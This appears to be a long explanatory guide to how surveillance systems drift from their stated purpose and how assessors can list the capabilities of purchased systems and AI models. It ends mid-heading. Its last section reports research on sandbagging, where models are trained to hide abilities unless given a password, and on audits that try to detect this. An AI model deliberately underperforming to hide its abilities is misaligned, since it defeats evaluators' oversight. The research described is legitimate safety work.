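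EU lawmakers made these changes in public. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gave outside opinions on the latest one in 2016 and 2020, before it became law. The changes are therefore not creep in Koops's sense, but they can still be unfair to people already in the database. An asylum seeker fingerprinted in 2006 could still have been in Eurodac when the police gained access in 2015, because the database kept applicants' prints for ten years.

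The new Eurodac system opened in June 2026 with some technical glitches, and countries were connecting to it gradually, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*. In June 2029, it will also start to cover people who receive temporary protection when large numbers flee to the EU at once. The law excludes Ukrainians who have had this protection since 2022. An assessor could study the 2029 extension now, because the law already sets its date and scope.

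### France's Olympic trial

In 2023 France authorised a trial of software that analyses camera footage of public places for suspicious behaviour. The stated reason was the 2024 Olympics in Paris, but the law allowed the trial to cover other events and to continue after the Games. Parliament later extended the trial to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics, and then to 2030, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a French campaign group that opposes the software.

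The latest extension also widened the trial. Police could previously use the software only at events such as concerts and football matches, for a few weeks at a time. They can now use it around buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation lasts up to three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. A ministerial order will list the buildings, so their number is not yet public.

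A trial should give lawmakers evidence before they decide whether to continue. Several groups evaluated this one, including an official committee that criticised the software's effectiveness. But a rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that the trial's conditions had not allowed definitive conclusions, partly because there had been too little time to choose and set up the software. That is a fair reason to run a better trial, but it could also justify extensions indefinitely unless lawmakers decide beforehand what should happen if the results are unclear.

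La Quadrature du Net calls the extensions a strategy of small steps that prevents real public debate. The steps were at least visible, since the French Senate debated the 2026 extension under a heading that announced the "prolongation and widening" of the trial.

French institutions also blocked some of the changes. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, found that an amendment extending the trial had no link to the rest of the transport security bill, according to a legal submission by La Quadrature du Net (2025). The following year, a joint committee of both houses rejected an amendment that would have legalized similar software in supermarkets. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops use such software anyway, although France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority have found it illegal. A researcher who counted only changes in the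 law would miss this use.

### New readers for French number plates

The same 2026 law let more agencies use data from number-plate cameras. It extended storage to one year and allowed officials to look up past movements outside a criminal investigation. It also made it easier for the state to use cameras in towns and car parks, and let the intelligence services analyse drivers' movements by algorithm. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes this as, in effect, a new intelligence technique. The Constitutional Council approved almost all of the law that summer.

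It is unclear whether anyone assessed the new law's effect on each of these camera systems before parliament voted. A car park operator that wrote its own assessment in 2024 could not have described a power that did not exist yet. But if it deleted plate numbers on the day drivers paid, and the law did not require it to keep them longer, the intelligence services would find little in its records.

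### Why systems drift

According to *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017), researchers often use the word *creep* to criticise surveillance but seldom study what causes creep. One popular explanation is that once a technology such as a database exists, people apply it to more and more problems until something stops them. Kornweitz takes a similar view, that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed.

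If the technology alone explained drift, similar systems would drift in similar ways in different countries, and those with the most useful data would drift furthest. TraceTogether fits this pattern poorly, because it held data on most of Singapore's population but the police asked for it only once. If public anger prevented further use, then the public's reaction explains the outcome at least as well as the technology does.

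Bøge and Lauritsen prefer to look at what people do with a system. Denmark opened a police DNA database in 2000 for serious crimes such as murder, rape and arson. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm wanted to solve a wave of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could extract DNA from cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles, which burglars tended to leave behind. The law did not allow police to register burglars, but they could register unidentified DNA from any crime scene. They could then compare the DNA of anyone they charged with burglary against the stored traces.

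The method led police to a burglar whom they eventually charged with 44 counts of burglary and theft, and most other districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all its other profiles combined. In 2005 parliament changed the law so that police could register burglars and most other people charged with crimes that carried a prison sentence.

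If staff improvisation is the main cause, we would expect drift to begin with a practical problem in one office and the law to change later. The San Diego case also fits, since detectives noticed a camera while looking for video of a shooting. Eurodac does not, because the proposals came from EU institutions.

Bøge and Lauritsen also argue that drift takes work and can stall. Their example is an EU plan to let police search each other's DNA databases automatically, which was due to work by August 2011. Some countries had no database, others had incompatible software, and the profiles did not match well enough to rule out false matches. Denmark was still not fully connected when they published in 2017. But they chose both stories to illustrate their theory, so neither is an independent test of it.

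Vendors may also cause drift by adding features to sell upgrades or reach new customers. La Quadrature du Net accuses companies of working closely with politicians for years to legalise video analysis. With BriefCam, drift followed updates and affected many customers at once, as it should when vendors are the main cause. Systems that governments run for themselves should then be relatively safe, but governments ran TraceTogether, Eurodac and the Danish DNA database, and all three gained new uses.

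The last explanation is that governments remove safeguards after a crisis. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a Swedish law of the 1970s that allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport. It usually affected no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a committee considered extending the law to citizens but refused, and another committee rejected wider powers in 1989. Sweden adopted a broader law in 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London, and the government cited the 1970s law as a precedent.

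This only partly supports the crisis explanation, because the limits stayed in place after the murder of a prime minister, which was also a crisis. Lawmakers also weakened some safeguards for administrative reasons. The 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found that this requirement was hard to meet in practice, so lawmakers lowered the threshold in 2015. The purpose of the surveillance stayed much the same, which is why Naarttijärvi distinguishes such "safeguard rollbacks" from function creep.

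Several explanations can apply to one case. The Danish police needed the laboratory technique, the gap in the law and an idea about how to combine them. But where an assessor looks depends on which explanation they find most plausible. They could anticipate improvisation by asking staff which problems they can't currently solve, and updates by checking the vendor's list of planned features. Studying the product would reveal little about future changes in the law, but the assessor could at least note which conclusions depend on a legal limit and recommend that the deployer store less data in case lawmakers remove that limit.

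### Why the known cases do not give a rate

The EFF, an American digital rights group, writes that police surveillance has suffered from mission creep "time and time again". Its examples include police enforcing traffic rules with technology that was sold as a way to prevent terrible crimes. Such examples can show that drift happens repeatedly, but not what share of systems it affects.

Readers can't work out how often surveillance systems drift from their purpose by counting news stories, because reporters miss an unknown share of the cases and don't write about systems that never drift. Suppose 1,000 cities have number-plate cameras. If 50 of the systems (5%) drift and reporters discover half of those, the public reads 25 stories. If 500 (50%) drift and reporters discover one in twenty, the public also reads 25 stories.

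The true number of cases of drift is almost certainly higher than the known number. Some drift stays hidden for years, as the French police's use of BriefCam did, and some leaves so little evidence that nobody ever finds it. But the known cases exaggerate the problem if a reader treats them as typical, because most systems may never drift.

Cases in which officials refused a new use are probably even harder to find. If a police chief asks a city for traffic video and the city says no, the only record may be an email. The French supermarket amendment is known because parliament works in public. *La lutte contre les caméras de surveillance est un combat* (Vogel, 2026) reports that more than 80 American localities have cancelled, rejected or switched off number-plate readers. Those that rejected the cameras never had a system that could drift, and others may have cancelled to save money. The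 figure also needs a comparison with the number of localities that kept their cameras.

### The few numbers with a denominator

Few published figures compare a later use of a system with all its use, but one exists for Eurodac, a database run by the EU agency eu-LISA. The agency's *Eurodac annual statistics 2025* reports that police forces and Europol made 1,103 searches in 2025 to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes, less than 0.1% of the system's traffic. National police made 362 of the searches and Europol made 741, according to an eu-LISA factsheet (2026).

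The figure suggests that police access did not turn Eurodac into an everyday police tool in its first ten years. The effect on asylum seekers was not necessarily small, though, because a single search can compare one fingerprint with millions of stored sets, including those of people with no connection to a crime. The figure also covers only searches made under the official procedure, and doesn't measure whether anyone later used the results for another purpose.

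Immigration control accounts for far more of the traffic than police searches, so somebody who worried mainly about the police could miss the larger change. In 2025 countries sent 283,879 sets of fingerprints from people they had found staying illegally, about a quarter of all transmissions. The original rules already allowed such checks, but only to see whether the person had applied for asylum elsewhere, and the system then erased the prints. Under the new rules it keeps them for five years.

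Two other cases offer partial counts:

| System | Count of the later use | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Eurodac | 1,103 police and Europol searches in 2025, less than 0.1% of traffic | What officers did with the results |
| TraceTogether | One police request by April 2022 | The number of investigations in which police could have asked |
| BriefCam in France | One known face search among 563 counted uses | Uses whose logs the software had deleted, and searches that officers did not mention |

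In all three cases, the later use was rare compared with the size of the system or its total use. This is some evidence that new access does not always lead to heavy use. But San Diego's police accessed streetlight video hundreds of times, and burglary came to dominate the unidentified profiles in Denmark's DNA database, so it would be wrong to assume that later uses stay small.

These counts also include only systems that had already gained a new use. They can help estimate how often officials used a new power once they had it, but not how many systems gain one. An audit of number-plate searches has the same limit. If it found that 2% of searches had no valid reason, a city still couldn't use that figure to estimate how likely its parking cameras are to become police cameras.

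### How somebody could measure it

To estimate how often systems drift, a researcher would need a complete list of them, including the unremarkable ones. Vermont's inventory of automated decision systems could provide one for a single state government. The researcher could pick 100 systems at random, record the approved use of each, and return five years later to check the settings, data connections and contracts, and ask staff how they actually use the systems. If ten had drifted, the estimate would be 10%, though with a sample that size the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%.

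A researcher measuring how often surveillance systems drift from their purpose would first have to choose a baseline. The use of TraceTogether data drifted from the government's promise, but police could lawfully request the data from the start. The use of San Diego's streetlights drifted from what staff told the council, though the ordinance mentioned public safety. Whether each case counts as drift depends on whether the researcher compares the use with the law, the paperwork or what officials said in public, so an honest study would report all three comparisons.

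The length of the study period matters as much. Bornholm's police found a new use for the DNA database within months of its opening, while Eurodac was more than twelve years old when the police gained access. A study that followed each database for its first five years would include only the Bornholm change. A long-lived database also has more chances to change, so a rate for temporary festival cameras would be a poor guide to a national fingerprint register.

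The current evidence doesn't support a percentage for surveillance systems in general. It doesn't support even the claim that most systems drift or the claim that drift is rare. The cases show that drift has happened in several countries, in purchased systems and in systems that governments ran themselves, with and without a change in the law. It is therefore reasonable to ask about later uses before buying a system. An assessor needs evidence about the specific system to call a particular use likely. A pending bill or an existing police request for the video would be such evidence.

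## Listing what a purchased system can do

An assessor needs to know what a product can do before asking about its later uses, but is unlikely to be given a complete list. They can build one from the contract, the manuals, the administrator's settings, the programming interface, the hardware, the data connections and the vendor's plans, though each of these leaves something out. For every function, the assessor should note where they found it, whether it works now, who could start it and what data it would use. The list will not include abilities of an AI model that only testing can reveal.

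### Contracts, manuals and update notes

The contract shows what the buyer has paid for. Many vendors sell a product in several tiers, so the assessor should also read the price list for the tiers above the buyer's. A function in a more expensive tier may already be in the software and need only a payment to unlock it, like the spreadsheet analysis in the town's assistant.

Contracts can also reveal equipment and data rights that nobody mentions in a sales meeting. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) argues that a close look at the city's 2016 streetlight contract would have shown that the lights were likely to carry video cameras and Wi-Fi, and that the vendor would own all the "processed data" from the project.

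Sometimes the deployer doesn't have the contract. When the inspector general for New York's police department (NYPD) asked for the terms of use of a social media analysis tool, the police could not produce them because another city department had arranged the purchase, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022). Even a complete contract may not mention functions that come with every tier, since the vendor has no reason to price them separately.

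Manuals cover those functions better. The assessor should read the administrator's manual as well as the user's, because it describes functions that ordinary users never see. They should also read all the update notes since the version the deployer first installed. BriefCam added face recognition in one of about fifty versions, so reading only the latest notes would not have been enough. But a manual may describe an older version, or a whole family of products with functions that the buyer's model lacks. It may also omit parts that the vendor has installed but not yet used.

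### Settings, interfaces and hardware

The assessor should then go through every settings screen with the administrator. Unlike the documents, the screens show which functions are on. In Mountain View, this could have revealed the statewide search setting before the first camera went live. However, this check can miss settings that a vendor hides from its customers or shows only to those who pay for them.

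Some unused functions would make a system safer, and an assessor who looked only for dangers would leave them off the list. For example, NYPD staff edited photographs in Adobe Photoshop before running them through face recognition software. Photoshop can log each edit, which would let a reviewer check whether staff had altered a face too much. The New York City Department of Investigation found that the police did not use the log and were unaware of how much detail it could hold.

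A programming interface lets other software send commands to the product. Its documentation lists these commands, some of which may have no button on the screen. For example, the town's assistant might accept a command to process ten thousand letters overnight, even though a clerk can paste in only one at a time. The function would be the same, but a manager could use it on every resident at once. The documentation will not list commands that the vendor reserves for its own staff.

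If the product is a physical device, somebody can open one and identify each sensor and radio. This can be worth doing because the documentation may omit a component, as it did for Google's Nest Guard, the central unit of the Nest Secure home alarm system. On 4 February 2019, Google announced that the Guard would work with its voice assistant, which meant the device had a microphone. The microphone was not in the published specifications, according to Fortune (2019), or in the user manual, according to Android Central's *Don't let Google and Nest off the hook for their hidden mic* (2019). The journalist Telford reported that the alarm had been on sale for 18 months by then.

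Google said that it had never meant to keep the microphone secret and that leaving it out of the specifications was an error. In posts quoted by the security company Sophos, it said that it had included the microphone for features such as the assistant and had not used it before the announcement. If that is right, the microphone had harmed nobody by then. A buyer could not have learned about it from the manual or the specifications, though a technician who opened the device would probably have found it in an afternoon.

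But the technician could not have known that Google was planning a voice assistant. Opening a device may also void its warranty, and it doesn't show what software can do if that software runs on the vendor's computers, as the town's assistant may. A cheaper option is to make the vendor sign a list of every sensor and radio in the device, with a penalty for errors. That would at least have given somebody at the company a reason to check the specifications.

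### Data connections and the vendor's plans

The assessor also needs a list of every database, mailbox and outside system the product can reach. The list should include what the permissions on each account the product uses allow, even if staff use much less. If the town's assistant logs in to the housing database with the administrator's account, it can probably read everything the administrator can.

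The list should also cover where the product's output can go. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2024) quotes the NYPD's drone policy, which states that NYPD drones do not use face recognition, but that police may take a still image from drone video and run it through face recognition separately. An assessor who listed only the drone's own functions would miss this use. A list of permissions has a similar gap, because it won't show that a clerk can copy a tax record from one window and paste it into another.

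Vendors sometimes share a roadmap, a list of features they plan to add. From it, the town might learn that a later update will let the assistant send messages without a clerk's approval. Patents can show what a company was considering years before it had a product, but they are weak evidence that a function is coming, because companies patent many things they never sell. Roadmaps also change, and a vendor may keep its most important plans secret. Neither source covers the plans of a future owner, such as the company that took over San Diego's streetlights. It makes sense to list planned functions separately from existing ones.

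### Searching for harmful combinations

Suppose the town's assistant has its eight extra functions and could draw on five data sources: residents' letters, the housing database, the tax database, staff mailboxes and public web pages. Four groups might use it: clerks, managers, the administrator and the vendor's technicians. That gives 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 combinations of one function, one source and one group. At 15 minutes each, the assessor would need 40 hours to consider them all, including combinations that make no sense, such as transcribing speech from the tax database.

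The 160 combinations would leave out some of the worst risks, such as translation combined with memory, because each includes only one function. Adding the 28 possible pairs of functions would create another 560 combinations, even with only one source and one group in each.

The assessor should therefore list the 17 separate items (eight functions, five sources and four groups) and then search for harmful combinations. One way is to work backwards from a harm. For example, a manager might want to know which residents have complained about the mayor. The manager would need access to residents' letters and a function that can gather information from many of them, such as the assistant's memory. If the memory is off, the assessor can record that this setting prevents the harm, so a later administrator knows what turning it on would do.

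Alternatively, the assessor could start with the most sensitive source, the tax database, and ask what each group could do with it that they cannot do now. For instance, a technician might see a resident's debts while fixing a fault. Both methods depend on the assessor's imagination, so it would help to ask a housing officer, or a resident who has had a dispute with the town, how somebody might misuse the records. The assessor would still have to decide whether a harmful combination deserves a full study.

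### What San Diego's police disclosed

Some American cities require their police to publish what their surveillance tools can do. Many of these laws follow the American Civil Liberties Union's model bill, Community Control Over Police Surveillance. In 2022 the New York City Department of Investigation found similar legislation in at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities.

San Diego based the first draft of its ordinance on Oakland's, according to Goodman and Paul. The ordinance led the San Diego Police Department to write its *Surveillance Impact Report Smart Streetlights* on the new streetlights that the council approved in 2023. The report states that the lights contain audio sensors, which the police will not activate, and that adding face recognition later would require a new round of community meetings. The department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight* notes that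 the lights could count vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, although the contract under consideration did not include this.

These are dormant capabilities, and the public could read about them before the council voted, but the information is scattered. The report's opening description says that the lights do not use gunshot detection and doesn't mention the audio sensors, which appear two pages later and again in an answer to a question from the public. A resident would have to connect these facts to ask whether a software change could turn the sensors into gunshot detectors. A single table listing each function and its current state would have made that question much easier to see.

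### What New York's police left out

New York's version of the ACLU model, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, requires the NYPD to publish an "impact and use policy" at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology. The policy must describe the technology's capabilities, and the public has 45 days to comment. The Act covers equipment "capable of" collecting or processing data such as video, sound or location, so it applies even if the police say they use the equipment for something else. But the council does not vote on which tools the police may use. The inspector general found that New York was the only city or county in its comparison where neither the community nor lawmakers had a required role in that choice.

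The New York City Department of Investigation reviewed the first 36 policies in 2022 and concluded that the police had largely complied with the Act. Its inspectors thought the description of number-plate readers was clear and comprehensive. But many other passages were boilerplate, and some policies became vaguer after public comment. When commenters pointed out that "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" had no standard definition, the police removed the terms from the policies on face recognition and social network analysis.

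The police had also grouped related tools under one policy. They put Digidog, a robot dog with cameras and microphones, under "situational awareness cameras", so the public did not learn how a walking robot differed from the other cameras in the group. The police argued that grouping saved time and spared officers from memorising repetitive policies. That argument is good for two models of the same fixed camera but poor for a robot. To check the groups, the inspectors asked for the police's internal list of tools, but it also grouped some tools and did not give each tool's functions.

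In 2023 the police introduced five more tools, including a new Digidog and a device that attaches GPS trackers to moving cars, without publishing any new policies. They said that new tools were merely "enhancements" of technology they had already described, according to City & State New York (2024). In the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the inspectors accepted this for four of the five tools, which the police had covered by adding notes to existing policies. They still found those policies incomplete, and repeated that Digidog needed its own policy.

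The inspectors' next review, published in December 2024, comes closest to the listing procedure described above. They compared the police's drone policy with operating manuals, purchase records and vendors' websites. The police had 98 drones from six manufacturers, and their policy said that the drones could collect video, thermal and location data. The New York City Department of Investigation found that it did not sufficiently disclose these capabilities:

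- flying without a human pilot, including patrols planned in advance
- seeing in the dark
- making two- and three-dimensional maps
- letting officers talk with people near the drone
- breaking windows to get inside a building

Some of the drones could also automatically keep the camera pointed at a person or vehicle. The inspectors found no record that the police were using the autonomous features, though the police planned to have drones fly themselves to emergency calls. The policy had therefore left out both dormant capabilities and functions already in use, such as talking to people who had barricaded themselves indoors.

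The inspectors did not expect the policy to give each camera's resolution and zoom, because these affect the quality of the data rather than its type. This is debatable, since a strong zoom can turn a view of a street into a view of somebody's living room. The inspectors' own list may also have had gaps. The police did not supply the manual for the model that can break windows, so the inspectors relied on its maker's website. A 2019 grant agreement indicated that the police had acquired four drones from two other manufacturers, but none of these were on the police's list, and the inspectors could not tell whether the police still had them.

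### New York's amendments

The New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025) describes three bills the council passed in April 2025 to strengthen the POST Act. Two of them deal directly with incomplete lists. The council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025) treats tools that differ in function as distinct and requires a new policy for each new and distinct tool. Its examples of distinct tools are fixed cameras, flying cameras, cameras on autonomous robots and cameras with face recognition. Policies must also name each product and its maker, unless this would endanger someone or interfere with an active investigation. A researcher who knows the product's name can check the police's description against the manual.

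The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54* (2025) lets the Department of Investigation demand an itemised list of tools and their functions. This should prevent a repeat of 2022, when the inspectors received a list that left out the functions. The police must also report every six months which tools they have acquired or stopped using.

Local Law 56 exempts routine software updates that do not materially change what a tool can do. An update like the one that gave BriefCam face recognition would not be exempt, but someone at the police department would first have to notice the new function. The Act also excludes routine office equipment that the police use mainly for administration. A general AI assistant used to draft letters might be excluded, even if it could also analyse photographs.

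The police had 270 days to bring their old policies into line. The NYPD's *POST Act* page shows that they reissued nearly all of them, including the drone policy, on 4 February 2026. They also wrote separate policies for four kinds of tool, including tactical robots and GPS trackers that officers fire at cars, which they had previously grouped with other tools.

The inspector general can recommend changes, but the police can refuse them. Of the 275 recommendations on all subjects that the police had received since 2015, they had rejected 47 and fully carried out 159 by early 2026, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2026).

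### Estimating what the list has missed

Two assessors can estimate how many functions they have both missed if they work separately and then compare their lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers use it to estimate how many faults remain in a program after an inspection.

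Suppose the first assessor finds 20 functions and the second finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second assessor has found 12 of the first one's 20 functions, or 60%. If they have also found 60% of all the functions, then their 15 are 60% of the total:

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the two assessors have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different functions, so about two of the estimated 25 are missing. This estimate is rough. If only ten functions had been on both lists, it would have been 30, and the assessors would have found 25 of them. The assessors also have to agree on what counts as one function before they count, since one might write "search" where the other writes "search by name" and "search by address".

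The estimate is too low if both assessors read the same manual. Suppose the manual describes 25 functions and omits another 15. If one assessor finds 20 of the functions in the manual, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the formula again gives 25, although the true total is 40. The estimate covers only the functions in the manual. Two people who had read only the Nest Guard's manual could have produced identical lists of its functions without suspecting that it had a microphone.

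The overlap is also misleading if some functions are much easier to find than others. Both assessors will notice a large button on the main screen but may miss a setting three menus down. The obvious functions then make up most of the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

New York's two drone lists would not give a sound estimate either. The inspectors made their list to check the police's policy, so they already knew what the police had written. Both lists also relied at least partly on what the manufacturers chose to publish.

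The town could do better by having one assessor read the contract, manuals and update notes while the other examines the settings, programming interface and data connections. Neither should see the other's list until both have finished. Dividing the sources this way can make the estimate too high, because a function that is prominent in the manual may be hard to find in the settings, which reduces the overlap between the lists. An overestimate is usually safer than an underestimate because it leads the assessors to keep looking. If the lists have nothing in common, the formula cannot produce an estimate, and the assessors should first check that they examined the same version of the product.

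## Finding abilities a general AI model does not show in ordinary use

An assessor could list every function of the town's assistant and still not know whether the model inside it can guess from a letter that a resident is ill. Somebody had to program the statewide search in Mountain View's cameras, so it had a setting that an assessor could find. But a model may or may not pick up the ability to guess illness while it learns from huge amounts of text, without anyone programming it to do so. The provider, like everyone else, has to test the model to find out.

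A model accepts any request that a user can put into words, so there are always more possible tasks than tests. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical paper by a master's student, proves that if no request ever repeats exactly, no finite number of tests can determine how a system will handle the rest. The proof covers a worst case, in which a system's behaviour on one request is unrelated to its behaviour on the next. Real models usually treat similar requests similarly, so tests reveal more than the proof suggests, but they never produce a complete list of a model's abilities.

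### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Suppose the assessor invents 100 letters, half with faint signs that the writer has a chronic illness, and asks the assistant which writers are ill. It gets 54 right, about as many as it would by guessing. The assessor can't conclude from this that the model lacks the ability. The request may have been unclear, or the model may have answered at once when it needed to work through the evidence. If a colleague rewords the request and the assistant gets 81 right, the model had the ability during the first test too.

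A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a more determined tester may get better results. A score can also be too high if the model guesses luckily or saw the answers during training, but a tester can guard against both by using many new questions. No similar precaution can make a failed test prove that the model lacks the ability.

Elicitation is the effort to raise the lower bound on what a model is known to be able to do. Its methods require different kinds of access to the model, and an ordinary deployer has only some of that access.

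| Method | What the tester needs | Whether the town has it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording requests and adding solved examples | An ordinary account | Yes |
| Repeated attempts | An ordinary account and a way to check the answers | Yes, within the vendor's usage limits |
| More computing time | Control over how long the model works, and money to pay for it | Only if the vendor offers the setting |
| Tools and surrounding software | A programming interface and someone to build the software | Sometimes |
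| Further training | The model's weights, or a training service from the provider | Rarely |
| Changing the model's internal activity | The weights and a computer that can run them | Only if the provider publishes the weights |

### More attempts and more computing time

Repeating a test can reveal an ability that a single attempt misses, because models don't answer the same way every time. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, one attempt will probably fail, but 20 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

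The best current measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They set far higher limits than usual, letting each model use 5 to 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

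Letting the model answer repeatedly improved its results on all five tests. The gain from the first submission to the best result ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether the model's answers were right and 9 points without it.

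These scores count a problem as solved if any of the answers was correct. This is a fair way to test for an ability, but it overstates how useful the ability is to someone who can't check the answers. A clerk with twelve different guesses about a resident's health would not know which to believe. Someone who already had some medical records could check the guesses, and so would get more out of the same model.

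Larger token budgets helped on some tests only:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

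The FrontierMath figure covers only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. In separate hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure their full ability.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder problems. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. The town would have this problem if it repeated the same ten-minute check after every update.

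In 2023 researchers estimated how much prompting, tools and similar additions could improve a finished model. Those models are now several generations old, and no single figure has replaced the estimates. In newer results, the gain varies by task, model and budget, so an assessor can't add a standard allowance for better elicitation to a published score.

### Tools and surrounding software

Most products wrap the model in a layer of software, often called a scaffold. The scaffold may prompt the model for a plan, run the tools the model calls, and return the results for another step. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. It used 139 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model had three attempts at each question.

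On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. This excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. GPT-5.5's score differed by only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The models' reasoning mode was off throughout, and the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the arrangement of steps may not explain the whole difference. The second weakness matters less to a deployer, who wants to know what the model can do with a different scaffold and tools, whatever the reason. Starace also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

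Building a good scaffold, the software around a model, used to take a skilled programmer, but other models can now do it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Its average accuracy across four tests rose from 49% without a scaffold to 76%, and all 57 runs beat the original score. This makes it easier to argue that someone could "readily" bring out an ability that the model doesn't show on its own.

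The town gets its scaffold from the vendor, so testing the finished product, with the same scaffold clerks would have, is a sensible way to learn what they could do with it today. But the result may not hold after the next update. If that update lets the assistant plan its own steps and send messages, an ability that failed in the old product may work in the new one, even if the underlying model is the same.

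### Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

When an elicitation method finds nothing, a tester usually can't tell whether the method failed or the model lacks the ability. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do badly on certain tasks unless the request contains a password, then use its score with the password to measure how much ability there is to find. They call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

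*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) was one of the main studies. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the earlier study found prompting and further training could bring out hidden abilities, but adding a signal to the model's internal activity could not. For writing code, only further training worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended further training, which most deployers can't do.

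The UK AI Security Institute made the problem harder by including honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two that hid abilities and three that didn't. It gave some of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the other team, which had to find the two that hid abilities.

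The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest ones. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, and got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

Prompting was the main cause of the mistakes in the first round. One sandbagger, Cedar, improved less with new prompts than some honest models did. Even prompts that seemed unrelated to the task sometimes raised an honest model's score. A sudden improvement after an assessor rewords a request is therefore evidence about the model's ability, but it does not show that anybody hid that ability.

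Further training worked much better. After training on a single worked solution, Cedar did at least as well as with the password. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking exercises that required tools. The investigators ran out of time to train it on that test. The researchers did so after the contest, and this revealed Oak's hidden ability too. Training Oak on other tests had almost no effect on its hacking score, so the investigators would have had to suspect the right ability before they could find it.

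Training also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points, so it could not reliably show which models were hiding abilities. This may not matter much to a deployer such as the town, which wants to know whether the assistant can identify sick residents and can leave the provider to work out why it failed to do so earlier.

Le and colleagues have since found an alternative to training. They record a model's internal activity when it answers properly and when it holds back, find how the two differ, and set a few internal values to their level in the proper answers. They tested this on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, compared with 90% to 103% for further training. Figures above 100% mean a model did slightly better than it had with the password.

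The method doesn't change the model's weights, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the difference in activity. But the tester needs access to the model's internals, which a town that rents an assistant doesn't have. The tester also needs examples of the model answering properly, which may be hard to get if the model always holds back. A difference found on one set of questions worked on other sets, but not on models that had learned to hold back in another way. On models with a stronger kind of lock, the method recovered nothing and further training recovered at most 19%.

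The two studies of internal activity also show that when one elicitation method fails, a different version of it may still work. In 2026, one way of changing internal activity matched the best known method on one type of question, although in 2025 it was reasonable to conclude that such changes don't bring out hidden abilities.

Success in these experiments may not carry over to harder cases either. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that the hidden abilities of many earlier test models were easy to elicit, so a method that worked on them may fail on a more capable model. Both sandbaggers in the Institute's contest were built from Llama 3.3, and only one team of investigators took part. Any undiscovered abilities in the town's assistant are probably ones that nobody has asked it to use, rather than ones it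 is hiding on purpose, so the experiments are relevant mainly as a check on how well the methods work when the right answer is known.

### Bringing out an ability or creating one

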